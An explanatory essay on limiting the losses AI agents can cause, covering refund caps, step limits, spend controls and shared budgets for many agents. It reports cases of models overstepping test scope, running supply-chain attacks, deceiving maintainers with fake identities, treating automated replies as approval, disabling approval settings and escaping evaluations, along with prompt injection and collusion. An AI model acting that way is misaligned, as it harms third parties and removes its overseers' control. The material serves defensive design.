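In September 2026 AISI published a more serious finding from its pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated security exercise, Astra attacked software outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people install) in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers who had to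 approve the code.

The test conditions made such behaviour easier. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks and given Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. The simulation had no internet access. AISI considers the test's main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

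Astra often asked for permission before acting. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In any envelope that relies on escalation, the software should therefore hold the action until a person explicitly approves it, and treat every other reply as a refusal.

In OpenAI's own tests, the two models ranked in the opposite order. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The results probably differ because OpenAI used its staff's coding tasks while AISI set a difficult hacking task. A model that stays within scope more often in everyday work can still leave it more often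 on difficult tasks. In one flagged case, Astra scheduled an automation after enabling every available action and turning off approval for individual actions, which shows that an agent able to change such settings can widen its own envelope.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that the company did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico likewise links the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI found.

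The shop can look for this problem by giving its agent honest requests that it cannot settle within its rules. For example, a customer may be owed $40 but have closed the card she paid with. The agent should escalate, but it might instead add store credit or promise a cheque by e-mail. Difficult requests are a sensible place to look because, according to AISI's *Incident Report* on a separate exercise, there is good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules.

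### From a finding to a limit

The red team's $45,000 refund shows that the payment software accepts any amount the agent enters. The shop can respond in four ways:

- It can remove the tool. This would prevent the loss, but paying refunds is the agent's job.
- It can narrow the tool's arguments, which are the values the agent supplies. The agent would then send only an order number and a list of returned items, and the payment software would look up how much the customer paid for them and has not yet got back.
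- It can cap the amount of a single refund.
- It can require a person's approval above a certain amount.

Narrowing the arguments is the best first step because it blocks this route without delaying honest customers. It also prevents the duplicate refund, since nothing is left to refund the second time. But the agent could still accept a false claim about a real, expensive order, so the shop also needs a cap or an approval rule.

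The team then repeats the attacks that worked and tries new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, and warn that a repair may introduce new risks. If the agent can no longer refund $45,000, an attacker may persuade it to issue $45,000 in store credit instead. The shop would then have to limit the store credit tool too.

Combining several defences seems to slow attackers down. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98 percent solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34 percent solved the last one, and the organisers found that challenges with several defensive steps held players up most. Even so, a single player capable of solving the last challenge would be enough to threaten the shop's refunds.

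### An envelope for the test

Red teamers try to make a system do damage, sometimes with its usual protections switched off, so a badly contained test can cause real losses, as several did in 2026.

In July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed a breach by autonomous agents. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI later confirmed the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI then introduced strict controls on its training and evaluations to address the weaknesses the incident exposed.

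Later in July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cybersecurity evaluations. A configuration mistake had left an outside company's test environment connected to the open internet.

AISI had its own incident the same month, but it had deliberately connected its agents to the internet to give them the conditions a human attacker would have. It had also disabled the cyber classifiers. AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

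AISI's instructions did not prevent this. According to OpenAI, whose model took part in the test, they identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid misusing the internet or manipulating people, and in some runs an error in the prompt led an agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Willison, who writes a blog about software, was not at all surprised by the outcome, given the open internet connection and the missing classifiers.

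The bound on losses grows with the time before someone notices a problem, which here was about three days. The behaviour began on July 25, but the security alert came only on July 28, because AISI relied on general security monitoring and did not monitor the exercise itself as it ran. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI has since decided to control network access in detail, to monitor evaluations live with software that can block an action, and to limit in advance what a misbehaving model could affect. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and said it would recommend controls to outside testers.

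The shop's test needs similar limits on a smaller scale. The copy should contain invented customers and no working bank details. Its e-mail tool should deliver only to addresses the red team owns, and it should have no other network access. A named person should watch the test and be able to stop it, and the software should end it at a fixed time even if no one intervenes.

Such limits can keep a mistake in the set-up from harming anyone. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error in a later AISI exercise, Zero Energy, gave two OpenAI models more access to a simulated company network than the researchers intended. The error made the exercise easier than planned, but the models had no route to outside systems because AISI had kept internet access off.

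### The worst case found and the worst case possible

This testing reveals only the worst case someone happened to find. Even if the shop runs 1,200 independent tests and the agent passes them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.25 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 400 refunds a day, that would be one failure a day. The calculation assumes that future requests will resemble the ones in the test, but a fraudster will look for requests that don't.

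Experts can also misjudge what a system can do. AISI spent five months building a cybersecurity test called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI said the results show the models' minimum capabilities and that their true capabilities are probably greater. OpenAI likewise cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not prove that Astra is reliable in every setting.

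The objection is right, and it is why limits should be based on the agent's permissions instead of red-team results. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output. On that assumption, the worst case for a tool that accepts refunds of up to $45,000 is a $45,000 refund, even if the red team has tried ten thousand times and never obtained more than $20.

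Red teaming then checks the analysis, and it can show that the shop's estimate of the worst loss is too low but not that it is too high. If the team causes a larger loss than the shop thought possible, the shop has missed a route or misunderstood a tool and must correct its list. A smaller loss does not justify raising a limit.

Attack success rates are still useful for choosing a model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends comparing models this way, because the rates differed sharply between models and more capable models were not always more secure. A model that resists more attacks would cost the shop less over a year.

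Basing limits on permissions is harder for an agent with a web browser and access to the company's accounts. If its developers must assume that it could do anything those permissions allow, they may be unable to quantify the worst case. A low red-team success rate can tempt them to deploy the agent anyway. They would have to remove some of its permissions to get a reliable figure.

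## Setting the size of each limit

Once the shop knows every way its agent can pay out money, it can set the limits based on how much it is willing to lose. It sets the cumulative limit first, because that determines the maximum loss for a day. The per-refund limit and the rate limit then determine how quickly the agent could reach that maximum.

### The daily cap

On the worst possible day, every refund the agent pays is wrong. If it pays out C dollars and the shop recovers a share r of them, the shop loses (1 − r) × C. Keeping this within the tolerable loss gives

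daily cap = tolerable loss / (1 − recoverable share).

The shop tolerates losing $5,000 a day and recovers 80 percent of the money wrongly refunded, so its cap is $5,000 / 0.2 = $25,000. An ordinary day's refunds come to $18,000, so honest customers would reach the cap only on days when refunds are about 39 percent above normal. The cap has to count correct refunds as well as wrong ones, because software that could tell them apart would block the wrong ones.

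The recoverable share needs the most care, because a small change in it moves the cap a long way.

| Recoverable share | Daily cap |
|---|---|
| 0% | $5,000 |
| 50% | $10,000 |
| 72% | about $18,000 |
| 80% | $25,000 |
| 90% | $50,000 |

A shop would probably estimate this share from its past mistakes, such as refunds that a clerk paid twice. But customers who receive money by accident often still have it when the shop asks for it back, whereas a fraudster will have spent it or closed the card. The shop should therefore use the share it would recover from a deliberate fraud. If that is below about 72 percent, the cap no longer covers ordinary business.

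If the agent can lose money in several ways, the shop must divide the $5,000 among them. Suppose it sets aside $1,000 for store credit and assumes it will recover none of the credit that customers spend. The cap on store credit is then $1,000 a day, and the cap on refunds falls to $4,000 / 0.2 = $20,000. If several agents pay refunds, the cap must apply to their combined total.

The period matters too, because if the count returns to zero at midnight, an agent could pay $25,000 just before midnight and another $25,000 just after, and the shop would lose $10,000 in one night. A rolling limit on the previous 24 hours prevents this, but it still allows a new loss every day until someone notices. If nobody checks refunds over a three-day weekend, a shop that wants to lose no more than $5,000 per incident would have to divide the cap by three, to about $8,300 a day. The agent could then do less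 than half of its ordinary work, so a short daily check by a member of staff is more practical.

### What the other two limits add

A $300 limit on each refund keeps a single mistake from using up the day's $25,000 cap and leaving honest customers waiting. Reaching the cap would take about 83 wrong refunds of that size.

The shop chose $300 because its staff can easily check the four or so larger refunds a day. A lower limit would make each mistake cheaper but give staff more to check. If 5 percent of refunds exceeded $150, for instance, a $150 limit would send staff 20 a day, which would take 40 minutes to check at two minutes each.

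A per-action limit can't stop someone from splitting a large payment into small ones. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) demonstrates this with software that puts a price on each of an agent's actions and compares the price with a budget. In one test, the software blocked a $500 refund as too expensive but treated coupons below a fixed size as safe, so ten $50 coupons paid out the same $500. Chen closed the gap by adding up everything one customer received over a rolling period and by checking a whole batch of payments before releasing any. The refund shop could add a similar limit, say $300 per customer per week. A fraudster with fifty accounts could still collect $15,000 a week, so the shop would need the daily cap as well.

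The rate limit gives people time to intervene. At 60 refunds an hour of $300 each, the agent pays out at most $18,000 an hour and reaches the cap in 83 minutes. Without a rate limit, it could send the same 83 refunds in a few seconds. The extra time is useful only if someone is watching, so the shop might set an alert for any hour in which refunds pass $5,000, well above the total for an ordinary hour. At the maximum rate, the alert would go off after 17 minutes. If a person stopped the agent 15 minutes later, it would have paid out $9,600, and the shop would lose $1,920 of that after recovery. Without the cap, the rate limit would still allow $432,000 of refunds a day.

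All three limits miss a small, steady loss. If $2,000 of the day's $18,000 goes to false claims, the agent stays within every limit, and the shop loses $400 a day after recovery, or $146,000 a year. The shop can find such losses only by auditing a sample of the refunds it has paid.

### When the cap is below ordinary business

If the shop could recover only half of a wrong refund, its cap would be $5,000 / 0.5 = $10,000. The agent would reach that a little over halfway through an ordinary day. To let the agent issue all $18,000 of refunds, the shop would have to accept a loss of up to $9,000 a day. Alternatively, it could leave the other $8,000 to its staff. At $45 per refund, they would have about 178 refunds to check, which would take nearly six hours.

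Changing the action itself may work better. Suppose the payment software holds every refund for a day so that staff can check for anything unusual. If they cancel 60 percent of the wrong refunds by value and later recover half of the rest, the shop loses 20 percent of what the agent wrongly approved. That restores the $25,000 cap. Honest customers wait a day longer for their money, and the delay doesn't help the shop on days when nobody checks.

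### A loop that cost $50,000

The inventory of the refund agent's actions left out the cost of running the agent. An agent's owner typically pays for each API call, which is a request from one program to another, such as asking the language model for its next step. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company, Mandiant. An accounting agent that nobody had attacked got into a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the loop disrupted business transactions that were under way.

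*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives more detail, but it is a company blog post and its details are less certain. In this account, the agent found a corrupted ledger entry, called a tool to reformat it, and kept trying to correct the entry after the tool failed.

The calls cost about $3.33 each on average, so a limit of, for example, $5 per call would probably have allowed most of them. A limit of 500 calls would have stopped the agent after about two minutes, at a cost of roughly $1,700. It might not have protected the transactions, since Churchill reports that the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and an agent can do a lot of damage to live records in 500 calls. Limiting that damage would require a separate restriction, such as allowing the agent only to propose corrections.

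Companies that sell access to language models offer spending controls, but some only send a message. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* explains that a spend alert notifies the customer's team when the month's usage reaches a threshold but does not stop requests. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a hard limit, which makes requests fail once spending reaches the set amount. The names can mislead. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* describes a "monthly budget" that let requests continue after the customer exceeded it.

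OpenAI warns that even hard spending limits are not enforced instantly, so spending can slightly exceed them. At the accounting agent's rate of spending, each minute of delay would have cost more than $800.

Many of these limits also cover a whole month, including those that Anthropic's *Set Spend Limit* describes for organisations and workspaces in its developer console. Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* also describes a monthly limit, which a workspace doesn't have until someone sets it. The accounting agent would have used up a $30,000 monthly limit in about 36 minutes. With Mistral's control, everyone else in the workspace would then have lost access until the next month or until an administrator raised the limit.

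A monthly limit is therefore a useful last resort, but the company also needs its own limit for each task or hour. It should also prevent the agent from changing the limits. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* notes that anyone with permission to manage the settings can raise or remove a hard limit.

### Limits on the number of steps

A limit on steps does more than save money. An agent that keeps trying also gets more chances to do something it shouldn't. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models this by treating each run as a series of attempts that can end in several ways. At each step, provided the run has not already ended, there are four probabilities:

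- s, that the agent completes the task within its permitted scope
- g, that it stops safely, by declaring the task impossible or passing it to a person
- e, that it takes an action with an effect outside its scope
- d, that monitoring software stops it

Their sum, h, is the chance that the run ends at that step. If the four probabilities stay the same throughout, the chance of a harmful ending within K steps is

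F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the run has ended by step K, and e / h is the share of endings that are harmful. Solving for K gives the largest number of steps that keeps the risk within a tolerance ε:

K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

Suppose each step has a 0.001 chance of causing harm and a 0.05 chance of ending the task, harmful endings included, and the shop tolerates a 1 percent risk of harm per task. Then K = ln(0.5) / ln(0.95) = 13.5, so the agent may take 13 steps. The risk is 0.97 percent after 13 steps and 1.02 percent after 14. With no step limit, it would level off at 2 percent, because one ending in fifty is harmful.

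Step limits reduce risk more when the agent can't complete the task. Suppose s is 0.04, g is 0.009 and no monitor is running. If the task turns out to be impossible, s falls to zero, and the share of runs that end in harm rises from 2 to 10 percent without a step limit. With the 13-step limit, the share is only about 1.2 percent.

In practice, agents are sometimes given tasks they cannot complete within their scope. Bouke examined 22 published incidents in which agents acted or tried to act outside their scope, and six involved such tasks. In 13 of the 22, the agent continued when it could have stopped.

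Making it easier for the agent to stop also helps, because it raises g. Bouke cites a benchmark of impossible programming tasks in which the option to abort lowered the cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent. The shop could give its agent a tool for handing requests to staff and never count using that tool as a failure.

The 13-step limit depends on the chance of harm being the same at each step, which is doubtful for an agent that has run out of legitimate ideas. If that chance were 0.001 for the first five steps and 0.003 after that, with the total chance of ending at each step still 0.05, the limit would fall to seven steps. An agent that knows its limit may also behave differently as it nears the limit, so Bouke warns that estimates made under one limit may not hold under another.

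The probabilities are also hard to get. None of the 102 safety evaluations in Bouke's audit reported everything needed to estimate them. The shop would have to record how and at which step each of its own runs ended, along with any forbidden actions its software blocked. Even then, it would need about 3,000 steps without harm to be 95 percent confident that the chance of harm per step is below 0.001.

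A 1 percent risk per task is also high for an agent that handles 400 requests a day, since about four would end in harm. A step limit can't reduce the risk below e, the chance of harm on the first step. To get below that, the shop has to narrow the agent's permissions so that fewer of its forbidden attempts succeed. The shop also still needs the daily cap, because it holds whatever the probabilities are.

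### Worst cases and expected losses

The cap formula treats every refund as if it were wrong, although nearly all are right. An alternative is to count each action as its expected loss, the probability that it is wrong multiplied by what the shop would lose if it were. If 2 percent of refunds are wrong and the shop recovers 80 percent of the money, a $300 refund has an expected loss of $1.20.

This approach suits a business with thin margins. Under the cap formula, the shop that recovers only half of its wrong refunds would have to stop its agent at $10,000 a day. But at a 2 percent error rate, it would expect to lose only $180 on a full day's refunds.

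Actual losses can be far higher than expected losses when errors happen together. At a 2 percent error rate and 80 percent recovery, a budget of $5,000 in expected losses would allow $1.25 million of refunds. If the agent had misread the returns policy and every refund was wrong, the shop would lose $250,000 after recoveries. An insurer can hold far less money than the sum of all its policies because its customers' houses don't usually burn down on the same day. But a single model handles all of the agent's refunds, so one misunderstanding can affect them all.

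Chen's proposal lies between the two approaches. For each action, the software estimates the extra loss compared with a safer alternative and adds a margin for error. If what remains of a fixed budget covers this reserve, the software deducts it and lets the action proceed. Otherwise it takes the safer alternative, such as drafting the refund for a person to approve. The reserves should be high enough that, with a chosen probability such as 95 percent, total losses never exceed total reserves. This works only if each reserve is large enough given everything that has happened so far, and Chen had not yet tested that condition directly on held-out data.

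Chen tried the method on five simulated customer-service requests, including a routine refund, a suspected fraud and a goodwill coupon. The table shows the average loss under each control and how much of the agent's activity the control allowed, weighted by how serious the actions were.

| Control | Activity allowed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed per-action limit | 75% | $287 |
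| Reserves, budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Reserves, budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Reserves, budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Reserves, budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

With a budget of 700, the reserves allowed slightly more activity than the fixed limit and about half the loss. This is good evidence that a per-action limit is crude, but Chen tested only five scenarios and did not compare the method with a combination of per-action, rate and cumulative limits.

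A second experiment showed that relying on a budget alone can be dangerous. Chen replayed 360 runs in which language models had worked on a database. With budgets up to 6,250 units, no run included a destructive action, such as deleting a whole table, and the average loss was at most $227. A budget of 6,500 units was large enough for one destructive action. More than half of the runs then included one, and the average loss rose to $947. A company that uses a budget should therefore also block irreversible actions, however much of the budget remains.

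Limits that are too tight also cause harm, which a test that counts only wrongful payments won't measure. Chen's simulation also includes a penalty for refusing legitimate requests, as a rough measure of the customers a shop would lose. Without that penalty, a control that blocks everything would look safest. At the refund shop, a cap of exactly $18,000 would leave some customers waiting on every busier-than-average day.

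The shop can base its daily cap on the worst case and the limits beneath it on expected costs. Raising the per-refund limit from $300 to $500, for example, would leave the $25,000 cap unchanged. It would save staff at most eight minutes a day, but the agent could then reach the cap in 50 minutes instead of 83. Unless that staff time is very valuable, the shop should keep the limit at $300.

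## Limits shared by many agents

A company can give each of its agents a sensible limit and still lose far more than it intended. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026, Max Planck Institute for Software Systems) gives the example of fifty purchasing agents, each of which handles one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it orders. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure per trading day, meaning money it could not get back if it tried to undo the purchases. The agents normally buy at different times and stay within that total, but when a supplier's prices jump, they all have a good reason to buy at once. If each agent places one $50,000 order, the company has committed $2.5 million without any agent breaking a rule.

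Dividing the tolerance equally would prevent this, but each agent would get only $5,000 of exposure a day. Even if the company counts just half of an order's value as exposure, an agent could spend at most $10,000 a day, but a typical order in the example is about $15,000. Most agents couldn't do their job even on a day when the other forty-nine bought nothing.

Mohammadi proposes that all the agents share one cumulative limit, based on how much money the company is likely to lose from each action rather than how much the agent spends.

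### Why agents act together

There are good reasons to doubt that agents make their decisions independently. If they don't, they are more likely to all buy on the same day, and separate limits work less well. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, warns that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". One reason it gives is that companies often build all their agents on the same language model, so the agents have the same blind spots. In one of its invented examples, five agents check transactions for fraud, and all miss a new scheme because their common model misreads it. The system then reports high confidence because every agent agrees.

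Using several models helps only partly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two of the models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Agents that share no weakness can also act together because they all respond sensibly to the same news.

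Mohammadi looked for this pattern in 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. In τ-bench, where agents use tools to serve simulated users, the kind of outside action an agent took, such as a payment or a deletion, depended on its task far more than chance would explain. The AgentDojo runs included 35 planted instructions that each reached at least 20 agents working on different tasks. On average, 84 percent of the runs exposed to a given instruction led to the same kind of outside action, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48 percent.

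The AgentDojo result is more worrying because it shows how a single prompt injection could affect most of a company's agents. The τ-bench result is less surprising, since agents given the same request should do the same thing. Mohammadi concludes that correlated action is the common case, but the data don't support so broad a claim. Benchmarks give many agents the same task by design, whereas the fifty purchasing agents manage different products.

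### Reserving before acting

The shared limit works like a bank account with money set aside for pending payments. Each order goes through three steps.

1. **Price the order.** Software outside the model estimates the order's residual loss after any cancellation, return or resale. It uses a cautious figure that the actual loss should exceed only 5 percent of the time. In Mohammadi's simulation, the company loses 25 percent of an order's value on average, but the cautious figure is 52 percent. A $50,000 order therefore has a price of $26,000.
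2. **Reserve the price.** The software checks three ledgers, which belong to the agent, the workflow it is part of and the company. If the order would take any of them over budget, the software refuses it. Otherwise it reserves $26,000 in all three.
3. **Confirm or cancel.** If the order goes through, the software confirms the reservation, which then counts against the day's budget. If the order falls through, the software cancels the reservation and frees the money.

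Nine orders of $50,000 would use $234,000 of the company's budget. The software would reject a tenth order, even if the agent placing it had bought nothing that day.

The software must check the remaining budget and reserve money for an order in a single operation. Suppose $30,000 is left and two agents each want to place a $26,000 order. If the software checked both orders before reserving money for either, it would approve both and the company would go $22,000 over budget. The software must also count each confirmation only once, even if a network fault causes it to arrive twice.

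The budget an agent checks must also be current. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent whose owner mistakenly authorises it to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A check immediately before each order would have prevented this.

The refund shop could use the same method for different kinds of action. Earlier, it split its $5,000 tolerance into $4,000 for refunds and $1,000 for store credit. With a shared ledger, it could instead keep the $5,000 whole and deduct 20 cents for each dollar refunded and a dollar for each dollar of credit. On a day when the agent issued no credit, the shop could pay its full $25,000 of refunds.

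### Who sets the price

The agent must not decide how much its own actions count against the shared limit, because it could then understate any of them. It might mistakenly describe a final payment as refundable, or do so because of a prompt injection. In one version of the simulation, colluding agents mislabelled their transfers this way and moved $1.0 million. The company's losses exceeded its tolerance in 77 percent of runs.

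Mohammadi therefore has the software work out the type of each action from evidence the agent doesn't control, including which tool made the request, which service the request goes to, and the receipt that later shows what happened. If the software can't identify an action, it charges the highest price among the types that fit. In their 2025 analysis, Reid and colleagues similarly recommend controlling what an agent can do instead of what it thinks. They compare this to companies requiring approval for large expenditures without trying to supervise their employees' reasoning.

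People still have to get the prices right. The company has to trust whoever writes the descriptions of its tools, the pricing software, and the records that link each agent to its workflow and owner. An error in any of these can let an agent spend too much, even if the ledger adds everything up correctly.

### What the simulation found

Mohammadi simulated a day of 1,000 time steps. The fifty agents place orders at random, and each is 100 times as likely to place one during the 50 steps after a price alert as in normal conditions, when the probability is low. On average, this gives about 24 ordinary orders and 125 prompted by the alert.

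With separate limits, the agents exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs. Average exposure was 2.4 times the tolerance, or $600,000. With the shared ledger, the agents stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs, so the true failure rate under these conditions is probably below 1.3 percent. Average exposure was about 0.48 times the tolerance, or $120,000, because the ledger charges 52 percent of each order's value while the average loss is 25 percent.

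Mohammadi then changed the number of agents and kept the tolerance at $250,000.

| Number of agents | Exposure with separate limits, as a multiple of tolerance | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | Under $250,000 |
| 50 | 2.4 | $600,000 |
| 200 | 9.7 | $2.4 million |
| 1,000 | 48 | $12 million |

With the ledger, exposure stayed near 0.48 times tolerance regardless of the number of agents. Twenty times as many agents placed about twenty times as many orders, which makes the figure of 48 less striking. A company with a thousand purchasing agents would also probably tolerate a larger loss than one with fifty.

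Some agents can start others to help with a task. If each new agent gets its own $50,000 limit and nobody decides how many agents there should be, the total has no ceiling. The Australian government report recommends capping the number of these sub-agents that can run at once and their combined use of resources. It also recommends giving each one narrower permissions than the agent that started it.

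### Split orders

An agent can get around a limit on single orders by splitting a large order into small ones, as Chen's experiment with coupons showed. This can happen without an attacker. In another of the Gradient Institute's invented examples, one agent tries to keep products in stock while another tries to keep cash in the bank. When the cash agent starts requiring the chief financial officer's approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent places several orders of $9,999, and the company loses its bulk discounts.

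In Mohammadi's simulation, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the limit. Separate limits let all of it through, and exposure reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The ledger let through $459,000 no matter how finely the agents split the transfer, because thirty orders of $1,000 use as much of the budget as one order of $30,000.

That is still a large theft, and it would use about $239,000 of the day's budget, leaving almost nothing for legitimate purchases. Limiting each agent to 5 percent of the budget cut the amount moved to $200,000. A shared ledger therefore works best alongside limits on individual agents, which stop a few of them from using up everyone's budget.

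### Stopping after the losses appear

A company could instead let its agents buy freely and use a circuit breaker, which is software that stops them all once losses reach $250,000. When Mohammadi's circuit breaker received loss data instantly, exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance, which many companies would accept. With a delay of 50 steps, exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no circuit breaker, because the burst of buying lasts only 50 steps.

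The longer delay is closer to what a purchasing company would face, since the company finds out how much it can recover only when it tries to cancel an order. The circuit breaker could react to orders instead of losses, but the company would then need to estimate the likely loss from each order, as the ledger does.

### When the prices are wrong

The ledger keeps the total price within the budget, but the company's actual losses depend on whether the prices are accurate. Mohammadi tested two kinds of error. In one, the software charged half the correct price. In the other, the prices stayed the same while a shared shock cut the average recoverable share from 75 to 25 percent. The middle columns of the table follow from the simulation's settings, assuming the agents use the whole budget.

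| Case | Orders the ledger allows | Average loss | Runs that exceeded tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prices | $481,000 | $120,000 | None |
| Half the correct price | $962,000 | $240,000 | 32% |
| Recovery falls to 25% | $481,000 | Up to $361,000 | 59% |

At half the correct price, the average loss is so close to the tolerance that ordinary variation pushes about a third of runs over it. Doubling the budget has the same effect, with 33 percent of runs exceeding the tolerance when this was tested. A manager who raises the budget because the company usually loses much less than the ledger predicts would therefore remove the safety margin.

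Prices that are too high block purchases. At four times the correct price, the agents could complete only 5 percent, by value, of the purchases they proposed. But staff would soon notice the refused orders, whereas a ledger with low prices looks correct until the losses occur. Mohammadi therefore recommends erring on the high side when in doubt.

The shared shock is harder to deal with, because the event that makes every agent buy can also make the purchases harder to undo. A supplier might accept one cancelled order but refuse forty. The software could raise its prices when it detects a burst of orders, but it would have to act very quickly. With a delay of five steps, 39 percent of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten steps was no better than doing nothing. In ten steps of the burst, the agents place about 25 orders, which at $15,000 each would use $195,000 of the budget.

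Delaying orders would give the software more time. In the government report, Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, and clearance periods during which the owner can still intervene. If every order waited ten steps, the software could detect the burst and reprice the waiting orders before sending any of them. Mohammadi did not test this combination, and it would not suit purchases that have to happen immediately.

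The company can also count the full value of every order against the limit. Its losses then can't exceed $250,000, even if it recovers nothing. This is the only version of the ledger that keeps the guarantee described at the start, a maximum loss that doesn't depend on any probability. But it blocks many more orders. In a test that mixed refundable and final purchases, counting each type at its own rate let through 1.8 times as much value as a limit on the full amount. The advantage fell to 1.2 times as the types became more alike. A company whose purchases are all hard to reverse would therefore give up little by counting full value.

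### The cost in refused orders

With correct prices and a budget equal to the tolerance, the ledger allowed every routine order before the price alert but only 14 percent of the orders the alert prompted. Most of the refused orders would have made sense on their own. Once the budget ran out, the ledger also refused routine orders until the next period began.

One of the two remedies Mohammadi tried was to let someone approve up to 50 extra actions in each period. With this allowance, 93 percent of the orders after the burst went through, and exposure rose by $75,000. Mohammadi doesn't count approved exposure as a failure, since someone chose to accept it, but the company could still lose the money. The company should decide in advance whether its $250,000 tolerance includes these exceptions.

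The other method limits each workflow to part of the company's budget. When one workflow misbehaved and had no limit, a normal one could complete only 48 percent of its work. Limiting each workflow to 60 percent of the budget raised this to 89 percent.

These costs may be overstated, because the simulation never returned money to the budget when the company undid a purchase. A real ledger could return that money, allowing more orders later in the day.

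### What constructed prices cannot show

In the main simulation, the prices are correct because Mohammadi calculated them from the same probabilities that generated the losses. A real company doesn't know those probabilities. It might have cancelled thousands of small orders but only two long-term contracts, neither during a shortage. The simulation had no failures in 300 runs, which shows that the accounting works when the prices are right, but not that anyone can get them right. Mohammadi calls finding the right prices the central open problem.

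The simulation contains no language models either, only agents that buy at random with fixed probabilities. It can't show how real agents would respond to refusals, for instance whether they would look for another way to pay. Reid and colleagues (2025) suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor that reflects how much the simulation differs from real use. An illustrative factor of ten would raise the ledger's upper bound from 1.3 percent to 13 percent.

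Pricing an action at a loss it should exceed only 5 percent of the time can also leave out large but unlikely losses. Suppose an action has a 4 percent chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its price would be zero, because it loses nothing at least 95 percent of the time, and the ledger would allow any number of such actions. Mohammadi notes that expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, works better. For this action, it is $800,000.

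Some losses have no obvious price. A leak of customer records, for example, harms people in ways that a company can't easily add to the cost of a cancelled order. Mohammadi suggested separate budgets for such harms but did not test the idea.

### Agents that belong to different companies

A shared ledger also covers only the agents of the company that runs it. If other buyers' agents react to the same price alert, the company can't refuse their orders and may not know about them. The government report distinguishes three situations: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents interact on the open internet with no common authority.

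Voluntary restraint is unlikely to protect a resource that many agents share. The government report cites GovSim, which simulates language-model agents sharing a resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the agents quickly depleted the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. If a company tells its own agents to use less, it leaves more for competitors' agents to take. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared platform to enforce quotas or charge for use of the resource. They also suggest circuit breakers that slow or stop all the agents when total use gets too high, with secret thresholds so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

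The open internet has no platform that could enforce such quotas. One option Reid and colleagues give for that setting is for a company to restrict its agents' tools so that the agents can't cause serious harm even together. Reid and colleagues argue only that these controls could all work in principle, and don't measure how much any of them would reduce losses.

Other buyers' agents give the purchasing company another reason to price its orders cautiously. A burst of buying across the market could leave a supplier with hundreds of customers trying to cancel at once. The company can't limit how much the others buy, but it can price its own orders on the assumption that it will recover very little if it cancels.

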